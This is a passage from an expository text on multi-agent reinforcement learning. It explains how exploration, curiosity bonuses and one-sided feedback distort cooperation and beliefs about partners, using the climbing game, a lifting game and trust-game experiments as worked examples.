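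The problem grows with the number of agents. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, measure it by the probability that at least one of n agents explores at a given step, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1, this probability is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Matignon et al. warn of a vicious circle in which agents adapt to a teammate's random move as if its policy had changed, and their adaptation then disturbs the other agents.

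### The climbing game

The lifting game concerned only the agent's choice. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows what can happen when both sides learn. In its "climbing game", two agents choose at the same time among three actions, here called A, B and C, and both receive the reward in the table. The last column averages each row to give the agent's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

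| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The highest joint reward is 11, when both play A. But against a random partner, A is the agent's worst action and C is its best. The partner's average rewards for A, B and C against a random agent are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also prefers C. Two learners that begin with heavy exploration therefore start by playing C together, for a reward of 5.

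They then improve one step at a time. The agent finds that B earns 6 against a partner playing C, so it switches to B. Its partner then finds that B earns 7 against B and switches too. They stay there because neither can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. Playing A together is also an equilibrium and earns 4 more, but whoever tries A first gets −30. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the learners moved from C to B in this way and kept earning 7.

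*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this kind of failure *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents settle on an inferior equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better when the others act arbitrarily. This can happen without large penalties. In one of the paper's examples, the best joint action gives a reward of 10, the agents get 0 if only one of them attempts it, and the alternatives give between 5 and 7. Against a random partner, the action needed for the 10 averages 3.3, while the alternative with the highest average gets 4.3.

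Wei and Luke say that the problem requires at least three actions per agent, which is true if the agents share one reward. With two actions each, both agents can prefer their second action on average only if playing it together gives a higher reward than playing the first together. Adding the two agents' inequalities shows this, because the rewards for mismatched actions cancel. In the lifting game, two actions are enough to mislead both agents because the rewards are separate, and a lone worker still gets 3 while a lone lifter gets 0.

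Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with learners that saw their partner's actions and kept a value for every pair of actions. The second group coordinated only slightly faster in a simple matching game. These learners had a separate value for each pair, but they still averaged those values according to how often the partner had chosen each action, and that averaging causes the problem.

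### Discounting bad outcomes

If many failures are due to a partner's exploration, an agent can give failures less weight. The extreme version is *distributed Q-learning*, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000. The agent raises an estimate when it sees a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game, its estimates become the highest payoff for each action, 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so it plays A. In the lifting game, a single success would permanently fix the estimate for lifting at 4, even if partners joined in only one round in a hundred.

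*Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses two learning rates. In a game with a single step, the update is

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q) if r is at least Q
Q ← Q + β · (r − Q) if r is below Q

where β is smaller than α. In longer games, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) replaces r. In the lifting game, where a lift brings 4 with probability p and otherwise 0, the estimate settles on average at

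4pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the agent estimates that lifting with the partners that joined 74% of the time earns 3.86, so it lifts, as it should. But it can choose wrongly when failures are real. If the agent can recognise an erratic partner that joins half the time, it estimates that lifting with that partner earns 3.64. Lifting actually earns 2, so the agent lifts and loses 1 per round compared with working alone. With these learning rates, the agent lifts whenever partners join more than 23% of the time, although lifting is only worthwhile above 75%.

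A β of about 0.03 would produce the correct estimate of 3.6 while partners act at random 40% of the time. But the same β would give 3.86 once they stopped. The right amount of forgiveness therefore falls as exploration falls, which is the idea behind *lenient learning*. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T that starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from results that are as good as its estimate or better. It learns from a worse result only with probability

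1 − exp(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long the lenience lasts. With θ at 1, the agent counts about 2% of bad results at first, 22% after 500 uses of the action and 95% after 1,000. The temperature depends on the agent's own count, however, so it matches the partner's exploration only if the two happen to fall together.

Wei and Luke found that different games required very different values of θ. With their best settings for the ordinary climbing game, the agent ignored at least half of the bad results for about the first 3,900 uses of an action. With their best settings for a version in which every reward was partly random, it did so for about the first 1,200 uses.

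Matignon and colleagues compared several methods on the same game, with rewards that were fixed, random for one pair of actions, or random for all pairs. Their table gives the share of runs, out of 500 per test after tuning, that ended with both agents choosing A.

| Method | Fixed rewards | One random reward | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
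| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

In the middle column, when both agents play B, the reward is 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only its best results estimates B's value as 14 and prefers it to A. Recursive FMQ does best because it tracks both the average and the best reward for each action, and gives the best more weight the more often it occurs. It still failed in 42% of runs when every reward was random, because an agent that sees only its own rewards has difficulty telling whether a low reward came from chance or from its partner's exploration. The method applies only to single-step games.

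### Nine hundred agents with one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 lattice with edges that wrap around. At every step, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got −D and the defector got 1 + D, where D ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours. A single deep Q-network chose actions for all 900 agents and learned from all their experience.

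The agents explored by softmax, with a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee varied the average temperature in the first half of that schedule. They then switched learning off and measured how often the agents cooperated over another 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.10. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

Cooperation fell steadily as training exploration rose, and it fell further when D was higher. The pattern held in populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with other network sizes, buffer sizes, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers. It also held when Weng and Lee connected each agent to four others at random. In "small-world" networks, which have some long-range links, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

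Weng and Lee conclude that the shared network is the main cause, because it has to serve agents in different circumstances and its internal representation degrades as they explore more. They support this with a second experiment, in which they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they looked for the highest D at which cooperation survived. As exploration increased, this limit fell steadily with one shared network, but with ten networks it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

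The two limits measure different things, though. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as surviving above 55% in the shared population but above only 15% in the grouped one, because the groups cooperated far less overall. They say they are comparing trends, not levels, but a low level has less room to fall. The comparison also gives no reason to think that splitting the network would produce more cooperation.

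Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, because five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 observations, and a network with 96 hidden units can give each its own values. Larger networks did not prevent the decline either. A more plausible cause, which Weng and Lee also propose, is that the same observation means different things at different stages of training. Four cooperating neighbours may be a stable cluster or a coincidence, so the stage of training acts as a hidden parameter. When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and a measure of training progress to the inputs, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly with exploration. (Developers can label stored data by its age for a similar reason.) Adding only the temperature helped up to moderate levels of exploration, and adding only the progress measure helped in a narrow range. This is puzzling, since on a fixed schedule the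 temperature already indicates how far training has gone.

Old data are an unlikely explanation. The replay buffer held 90,000 transitions, and the 900 agents produced 900 per step, so it covered only about the last 100 steps, or about 0.1% of training. Partners are unlikely to have changed much in that time. Larger buffers also led to more cooperation when exploration was low.

A simpler explanation is that exploration changes whether cooperating is worthwhile. A defector always earns D more than a cooperator in the same round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the neighbours more cooperative later. With D at 0.25, a neighbour's cooperation is worth 1.25. Counting only the next round, cooperating must therefore raise the chance that neighbours cooperate by about 20 percentage points. If it normally raises that chance by 30 points but a third of the neighbours' moves are random,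 the increase shrinks to 20 points and cooperating no longer has an advantage. Weng and Lee reject incentives as the explanation because cooperation fell even when payoffs were fixed, but whether cooperating is worthwhile also depends on the neighbours' behaviour, which was not fixed.

The agents also chose their actions partly at random during evaluation. As training exploration increased, the gap between the network's values for cooperation and defection shrank towards zero. At a temperature of 0.10, softmax picks the better action 73% of the time if the gap is 0.1, but only 52% if it is 0.01. Some of the measured change may therefore have occurred because the agents were nearly indifferent between the two actions, not because they had learned to prefer defection. Weng and Lee report another test with exploration "disabled" by a temperature of 1, but under their own formula that setting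 is more random than 0.10. The evidence that heavy exploration left these agents less cooperative is much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

### Reducing exploration over time

The standard remedy, called *annealing*, is to explore heavily at first and less as training goes on. It works for the agent's own random moves. Sutton and Barto note that if ε, the agent's share of random moves, gradually falls in the cliff walk, Sarsa and Q-learning both end up with the shortest route. The theory requires that the agent try every action infinitely often while ε falls to zero. In a task with one state, setting ε to 1/t at step t meets both conditions.

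Annealing also works if a partner explores but has a fixed underlying policy, though it can be slow. Suppose partners in the lifting game act entirely at random during the agent's first 1,000 lifts, so that lifting earns 2 on average. The partners then stop exploring, and lifting earns 3.6. An agent that averages all its experience needs another 1,667 lifts before its estimate passes 3. Until then it works alone except when it explores, and with ε at 0.05 it lifts in only 2.5% of rounds, so those lifts take about 67,000 rounds. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would pass 3 after about 10 lifts, or 400 rounds. But it would also be less stable, and two failures in a row would lower it from 3.6 to 2.92.

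Annealing may not help at all if the partner is also learning. Suppose the partner in the lifting game has the same rewards as the agent. Both act at random at first, so lifting earns 2 on average and both learn to work alone. The partner then lifts only by accident, in ε/2 of rounds, so lifting earns 2ε. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes lifting look worse, because its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. If both had already preferred lifting, each would lift in 1 − ε/2 of rounds, and lifting would beat working alone at any ε below 0.5.

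By the end of such a run, the training data describe the partner accurately, since it really does work alone. The early random exploration has changed the partner's policy as well as the agent's estimate of it. Weng and Lee's results fit this account, because the populations that had explored most still cooperated least long after the buffer had discarded the early, more random experience.

Claus and Boutilier proved that with suitable annealing and learning rates, agents that share a reward will almost surely reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. They also explained that escaping a worse equilibrium late in learning is slow because agents test alternatives less often as exploration declines, and each test changes their estimates less as the learning rate shrinks. Learners that track their partner's past choices have a similar problem, because a long record takes a lot of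 new evidence to overturn. Claus and Boutilier reported that using only recent history had helped in early experiments.

Whether two learners find the best joint actions depends heavily on their exploration schedule. In Claus and Boutilier's "penalty game", both agents get 10 if they both play A or both play C, and 2 if they both play B. If one plays A and the other C, they get a penalty, and every other combination pays 0. With a penalty of −100, Claus and Boutilier expected learners to settle on B almost every time. Matignon and colleagues nevertheless got Q-learning to reach a reward of 10 in 97% of runs by tuning the exploration schedule. They found that the tuning was specific to each task and that changing a single setting could make the learners fail.

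Agents can also explore less randomly. Claus and Boutilier tried rating each action by its best possible result, multiplied by the probability that the partner would take the action needed to reach it. In the penalty game with a penalty of −10, agents that did this found a reward of 10 every time. Agents that rated actions by the best possible result alone did badly, because they could not agree on which of the two best results to aim for.

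An agent might also deliberately accept losses to get its partner to cooperate. In the two-sided lifting game, suppose both agents work alone and the partner has ε at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the agent lifts every time, the partner needs about 13 accidental lifts, or 260 rounds, to learn that lifting is now the better choice. The agent loses about 730 in rewards during those rounds. Afterwards it gets 3.8 per round instead of 3, so it recovers the loss in about 910 more rounds. Claus and Boutilier point out that an agent that heavily discounts future rewards may never take that risk.

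## Curiosity and the pull of unpredictable partners

Unlike random exploration, a curiosity bonus can give an agent a reason to look for particular partners. The agent maximises r + β · b, where r is the ordinary reward, b is the bonus and β is its weight. The agent looks for different things depending on how developers define b, and under some definitions an unpredictable partner stays attractive throughout training.

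### Four kinds of bonus

A *count-based* bonus is highest in situations the agent has rarely met. A common form is

b = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where few screens ever repeat exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used *pseudo-counts* instead, which come from a model of how common each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before it trains on that screen once more, and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a state that made up 10 of the first 100 steps, ρ is 10/100 and ρ′ is 11/101, and the formula gives 10, as it should.

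A *prediction-error* bonus is highest where the agent's model of the world is wrong. If the model gives the next state s′ probability q(s′ | s, a), the bonus is

b = −log q(s′ | s, a)

Many versions use the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

*Random network distillation* (RND) also pays for prediction errors, but on an artificial problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a neural network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output on the observations the agent had collected. The bonus is

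b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The copy is accurate on familiar observations and poor on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus measures novelty. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents that were not given the game score consistently found more than half of the rooms.

A *learning-progress* bonus is highest where the model is improving. It compares the errors L that an older and a newer version of the model make on the same data:

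b = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

Suppose the agent in the lifting game predicts whether its partner will join (1 for yes, 0 for no) and starts by predicting 0.5. With steady partners, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0 as it learns. With erratic partners, 0.5 is already the best prediction, so the error stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains.

| Bonus | What the agent seeks | With steady partners | With erratic partners |
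|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Rarely visited situations | Fades | Fades |
| Prediction error | Outcomes its model gets wrong | Fades | Stays at 0.25 per lift |
| RND | Observations unlike earlier ones | Fades | Fades |
| Learning progress | Situations where its model improves | Pays 0.25 in total | Pays nothing |

The reward for learning progress depends on the agent's starting prediction. An agent that began by predicting 0.9 would receive a total reward of 0.16 from erratic partners and 0.01 from steady ones. In both cases, the rewards stop once the agent has learned what it can.

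An RND bonus fades at a rate that is hard to predict. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate depends on how the network happens to learn and has no defined relation to the number of visits. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the bonus can also fade too soon because the copying network generalises. A new partner that looks like earlier ones might then bring no bonus, even if it behaves differently.

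### The noisy television

A thought experiment illustrates the best-known problem with curiosity. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction errors comes across a television showing random static. It can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never runs out and the agent stays in front of the screen. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* calls this a *stochastic trap*. A coin that the agent can keep flipping would trap it too.

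Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. More exploration directly addresses only the first. An unpredictable partner can cause the other three problems. Erratic partners are random by definition, and a partner that acts on private information will look random to an agent that cannot see that information. When a partner is still learning, each change in its behaviour makes old predictions wrong. Prediction error and learning progress can then both rise again, so the agent may keep returning to a partner whose behaviour it has already learned several times.

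RND avoids the problem of random outcomes, because f always gives the same output for the same observation. But it still gives a bonus for observations that look new. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small maze with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots moved to random places at the start of each episode. The new arrangements kept producing an RND bonus throughout training. Agents with the bonus spent time in the corridor and collected less of the maze's reward than agents without it. Erratic partners in the lifting game do only two things, so the bonus for meeting them runs out. The bonus might last much longer for a partner whose movements never look quite the same.

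Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. The *intrinsic curiosity module*, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, first learns to infer the agent's action from two successive states. It then measures prediction error only on the features useful for this inference. This should filter out a television, but it may not filter out a partner, because partners respond to the agent or share its work. In the lifting game, the load moves only if the agent lifts, so whether it moved helps the module infer what the agent did. The features would therefore include the load's movement, and erratic partners would still cause prediction errors.

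Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, combined curiosity with a preference for control. They trained agents in a grid with slippery ice, where movement was partly random, and lava that ended the episode. Some agents received a bonus for *information gain*, the amount by which they expected their next observation to change their model. These agents explored most thoroughly but often slid from the ice into the lava. Even for a perfect learner, information gain falls to zero more slowly on ice than on solid ground.

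Another bonus was *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. It is the largest mutual information between action and outcome that the agent can achieve by varying its actions. Agents given only this bonus never left their starting state. Agents rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once they had recognised it. The advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn their own representation of the grid from images.

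If the outcome in the lifting game is whether the load moves, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment with a steady partner, because lifting always moves the load and working alone never does. With an erratic partner, it has about 0.32 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore favour steady partners, and its data would make partners look more reliable than they are.

### Curious agents among scripted partners

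In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) tested how strongly random partners attract a curious agent. The agent stood in the middle of a room and could only turn to look around. In each quarter of the room, one or two spheres followed a script. One script kept its sphere still, another moved it back and forth, and a third moved it at random. The fourth imitated living things, for example by making one sphere chase another or making a sphere hide when the agent stared at it. The agent received no task reward, and Kim and colleagues measured how well it learned to predict the spheres.

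They used a learning-progress bonus in which the older model is a running average of past versions:

θ_old ← 0.9995 · θ_old + 0.0005 · θ_new

The agent therefore needs to store only one extra model. It needed fewer observations to learn than agents with any other bonus in seven of eight tests with different lifelike behaviours, and made better final predictions in six. Kim and colleagues also tested a bonus based on *disagreement*, the variance between the predictions of several models. This variance should disappear for a random partner once all the models learn its probabilities, but the models did not converge for complex behaviours, and the agent was still attracted to noise. The plotted error bars cover only each method's best five runs out of ten.

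The results were quite different when the agent had to start the interaction itself. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, put a virtual infant in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The infant could move about and swing its arms. If it pointed at something for five steps, the caregiver began a game. Pointing at the caregiver started hide and seek. If the infant pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled it to the infant, and if it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw it around the room. The infant's only reward was its curiosity bonus. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game during 20 million steps of training, averaged over three runs.

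| Bonus | Hide and seek | Rolling ball | Thrown ball | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress (fixed delay) | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress (running average) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

For the infant with the prediction-error bonus, the rolling ball acted as a noisy television. The infant asked for the ball again and again, then spent most of the game knocking it back and forth between its own arms. Its model's errors stayed high even on these experiences, which it had practised most. The ball's physics attracted the infant, and the caregiver mattered mainly because it supplied the ball. This infant's model also predicted other infants' experiences less accurately than the models of the RND and disagreement infants did.

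The bonus that worked best for Kim and colleagues did worst here, producing fewer games than random actions did. This is possibly because their agent only had to look at behaviour already under way, whereas the infant had to discover that pointing had any effect. A bonus for improving existing predictions may give an agent little reason to try an action whose effects it has never seen.

Doyle and colleagues then varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% of episodes to 99%, using the disagreement bonus. Infants with responsive caregivers learned to predict the balls and the caregiver much better than infants with unresponsive ones in situations typical of a responsive caregiver, and only slightly worse in situations typical of an unresponsive one. Skewing training towards the richer kind of encounter therefore did little harm to prediction. The infants had no task to perform, so the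 experiment cannot show whether the skew would have led to worse decisions.

### A choice of two rooms

Suppose that during training, the agent in the lifting game can choose between a room of steady partners and a room of erratic ones. It receives a bonus of β times the variance of its partner's action, but only when it lifts, because it can't learn how its partner acts otherwise. The variance is 0 for steady partners and 1/4 for erratic ones. The squared error in a prediction-error bonus would settle at the same values. The total reward for lifting is 4 in the steady room and averages 2 + β/4 in the erratic room, so the agent prefers the erratic room when β is above 8.

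With β at 10, lifting in the erratic room yields 4.5, including the bonus, so an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 will choose that room 95% of the time. In deployment, the agent can't tell from the room which kind of partner it has, because there are no rooms, so it needs a single estimate for lifting. Partners join in 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100% = 52.5% of the rounds in its data. Lifting therefore appears to earn 2.1 in ordinary rewards, and the agent works alone for 3. With the partners it meets in deployment, lifting would earn 3.6.

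The bonus has caused two errors here. While it is in force, it changes which policy is best, so the agent gives up 4 per round in the steady room for 2 in the erratic one. It also changes the data, and that error remains after the developers remove the bonus from the rewards. An agent that left the bonus in its estimate would value lifting at about 4.5 and would correctly lift in deployment, but only because the bonus had raised its estimate.

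Phasing out the bonus also leaves the proportions wrong. Once β drops below 8, an agent with separate estimates for the two rooms moves to the steady one, and its new data go from 95% erratic partners to 95% steady ones. If it averages all its experience and has already lifted 10,000 times, it needs another 10,000 lifts before the overall estimate passes 3. The estimate then keeps rising towards 3.9, above the true 3.6. This overestimate does no harm with these deployment proportions, but if most partners in deployment were erratic, it would lead the agent to lift when it should work alone.

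### The effect of bonuses across Atari games

A bonus can also distract an agent in tasks without partners. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added four bonuses to the same learning agent, Rainbow, a descendant of DQN: two kinds of pseudo-count, RND, and the intrinsic curiosity module. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the pseudo-counts and RND each averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy exploration. The bonuses made no visible difference on five of six other games known for sparse rewards, and ε-greedy exploration did clearly better on the sixth, *Gravitar*.

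Across 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. The researchers retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games and got much the same result. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help on the hard games. The researchers suggest that the field had mistaken success on one game for general progress.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with a different learning algorithm. Across 61 Atari games, an agent with an RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it. Despite this near-even average, the bonus had large effects in some games, greatly improving results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and making them much worse on *James Bond*.

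### Separate policies for exploring and performing

One remedy is to train two policies, as in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021). An exploration policy pursues both the bonus and the ordinary reward. A second policy learns from the data the first collects, using only the ordinary reward. Developers would deploy only the second policy, so the bonus no longer changes which policy counts as best.

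They tested the idea in two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent has to cross a grid to a far corner, so seeking novelty helps it reach the reward. In Hallway, the agent does best by stopping at a goal, but unexplored cells beyond it may attract a curious agent. In three of the harder tasks, the second policy reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy methods. Separate policies were also less sensitive to the size of the bonus and to how fast it faded.

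However, the improvement was uneven. In a Hallway task with 20 cells before the goal and 20 beyond it, separate policies with a count-based bonus raised the average return from 0.55 to 0.70. In a mid-sized DeepSea task, the same change lowered it from 0.94 to 0.65. A DQN-based version did well in DeepSea, but with the count-based bonus its average return was negative in every Hallway task.

Schäfer and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between the two policies. The actor-critic versions, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, correct for this difference with importance weights based on how likely each policy is to choose an action. In the two-room example, a second policy that always chose the steady room would give each visit there a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. A few rounds would then determine most of what it learned. Schäfer and colleagues found that some of the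 sudden drops in returns coincided with unstable weights. Penalising differences between the policies made the returns steadier.

Even perfect weights of this kind correct only for the agent's own choices. To recover the true value of 3.6, developers would also have to reweight the two kinds of partner to match how often the agent will meet each one in deployment.

### Bonuses that may not cost reward

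Chen and colleagues' own method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation* (EIPO), keeps the bonus but limits what the agent may give up for it. A policy trained with the bonus must earn as much ordinary reward as the best policy trained without it. Nobody knows that best amount in advance, so the method also trains a policy on ordinary rewards alone and uses it for comparison. The policy with the bonus maximises

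(1 + α) · r + b

where b already includes its weight. If this policy earns less ordinary reward than its counterpart, α rises and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's data, which works only while they behave similarly.

When β is 10 in the two-room example, the steady room yields 4(1 + α) and the erratic room yields 2(1 + α) + 2.5. The agent returns to the steady room once α is above 0.25.

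Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus and a 0.59 probability of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, so no single schedule would have suited them all. Chen and colleagues also tested an adapted version of decoupled exploration, which kept the two policies similar without requiring equal ordinary rewards. This version did no better than a plain RND bonus with rescaled game rewards. EIPO's gains were less consistent in early tests with the intrinsic curiosity module.

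EIPO therefore works well when a bonus draws the agent away from its task. It does not make the data representative, because its constraint applies to reward in the training environment. In the two-room example, the agent would end up with mostly steady partners and an estimate close to 4.

### When wider exploration helps

Exploring beyond what a training task requires can also prepare an agent for situations it will meet later. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a 5 by 5 grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it started in a different corner. One group of Q-learning agents explored ε-greedily. The other chose the action with the highest value of

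Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of exploration. Both groups quickly learned the best route in training. The agents that sought out rarely tried actions also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied more. The bonus affected only which action the agent took and never entered the rewards it learned from, so it could not distort the values themselves.

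For larger tasks, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu replaced the count with a measure of *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. They trained several networks to predict the full distribution of returns, and had the agent explore where the networks' predictions differed. In the lifting game, the return from lifting with an erratic partner is 0 or 4 with equal probability, a variance of 4 that more data cannot reduce. Once all the networks have learned this distribution, their predictions agree, so the agent has no reason to keep visiting erratic partners.

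On Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels, their agent's median score on the test distribution was almost three times that of the method they built on. Exploring by total uncertainty, which also includes irreducible uncertainty, did significantly worse than exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone. In Crafter, a survival game that also generates a new world each episode, changing only the exploration method raised the score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

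These results are consistent with the two-room example. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu assume that one policy is best in every environment the agent might face. Under that assumption, an agent that has visited every part of the grid can act well from any starting point, and how often each part appears in its data matters little. The lifting game with hidden types has no such policy, because the best choice with a stranger depends on how common each type of partner is.

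The benefit also depends on how well the agent explores. *Explore-Go* (2024) gave agents on Procgen up to 200 steps of pure exploration, guided by an RND bonus. The paper suggests that this exploration may have worked poorly, because methods designed for a single task often do badly when every episode brings a new level.

Agents can also direct their exploration at cooperation. *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2024) describes EMAX, a method in which each of several cooperating agents trains a group of value estimates and uses them to find states and actions where the agents may need one another. Adding EMAX to three existing multi-agent methods made learning faster and more stable. In the lifting game, a method like this should favour lifting over working alone, because only the value of lifting depends on the partner. The agent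 would then collect more data on partners.

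## Beliefs about partners that are never tested

An agent that stops exploring too soon can keep a false belief about a partner indefinitely. Suppose the agent in the lifting game now meets the same partner every round, and this partner joins 90% of the time. The agent lifts twice, averages the results, and then always takes whichever action looks better. The average is 4 if the partner joined both times and 2 or 0 otherwise, so the agent keeps lifting only after two successes. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the other 19% of cases, the agent works alone for good. Lifting would have earned 3.6 per round on average, but an agent that works alone never finds out whether its partner would have joined.

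This is *one-sided feedback*, meaning the agent learns how a partner behaves only when it chooses to deal with that partner. If the agent keeps updating its average and gives up once lifting appears to earn less than 3, it can abandon the partner even after two early successes, because a failure on the third lift lowers the average to 2.67. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the probability that the agent abandons a partner that joins with probability p (at least 75%) is 3(1 − p)/p, which is one third for this partner.

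Misplaced trust is much easier to correct. An erratic partner, which joins half the time, has a 25% chance of joining both of the first two lifts, in which case the agent wrongly continues. But each further lift gives the agent new evidence, and on average it gives up after about 3.5 more lifts, having lost about 3.5 in rewards. An agent that has wrongly abandoned a good partner loses 0.6 per round, so it loses that much in six rounds and then keeps losing.

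Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March offer the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. In the lifting game, an agent that averages its rewards would never give up lifting if the reward were always exactly 3.6, but it often gives up when the reward is either 4 or 0 with the same average. It therefore appears to dislike risk, although nothing in its rewards penalises risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose a poor-looking option less often without avoiding it completely.

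The same mechanism affects how people judge one another. Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people see less of those they dislike. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people see each other often. For example, someone who has to share an office with a colleague they dislike keeps getting evidence about that colleague.

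### Evidence from a trust game

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the effect of one-sided feedback in an experiment published in 2010. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes its design. Participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. If a participant sent the money, it quadrupled, and the stranger had chosen either to split it evenly or to keep it all. One group never learned what the strangers had done. A second group found out only about strangers they had trusted, and a third found out about everyone.

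The figures here come from Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, an account of the study for general readers. The study had 120 participants, and each decision involved €7.50, which became €30 if sent. Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did, so sending the money earned €12 on average, compared with €7.50 for keeping it. Participants who received feedback on everyone raised their estimate to 71% and sent the money 70.1% of the time. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias vanished in this group, although on Dean's figures it shrank from 28 percentage points to 9. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic.

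One-sided feedback was thus little better than none, but the hot stove effect may not fully explain why. Unless participants in the second group trusted very few strangers, they must have seen many strangers share the money. An agent that simply averaged those results would have become more optimistic. But people who decide whom to trust by watching a video can attribute good results to their own judgement and still assume that the strangers they rejected would have kept the money.

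This underestimation seems to be common. According to Fetchenhauer and colleagues, about 75% of people in such games typically prove trustworthy, and participants underestimate this figure by about 20% to 30%. In each of 51 seminars for senior managers at an international bank, the managers underestimated it by at least 15%.

### Biased averages

When an agent's early results determine how much more data it collects, its averages can be biased even if every reward is representative. Suppose many agents each have ten rounds with the partner that joins 90% of the time. Each agent lifts twice, then lifts eight more times if both lifts succeeded and otherwise stops. The agents that continue average a reward of 3.68 per lift, and the others average 2 or 0. The mean of all the agents' estimates is 3.34, below the true average of 3.6 per lift.

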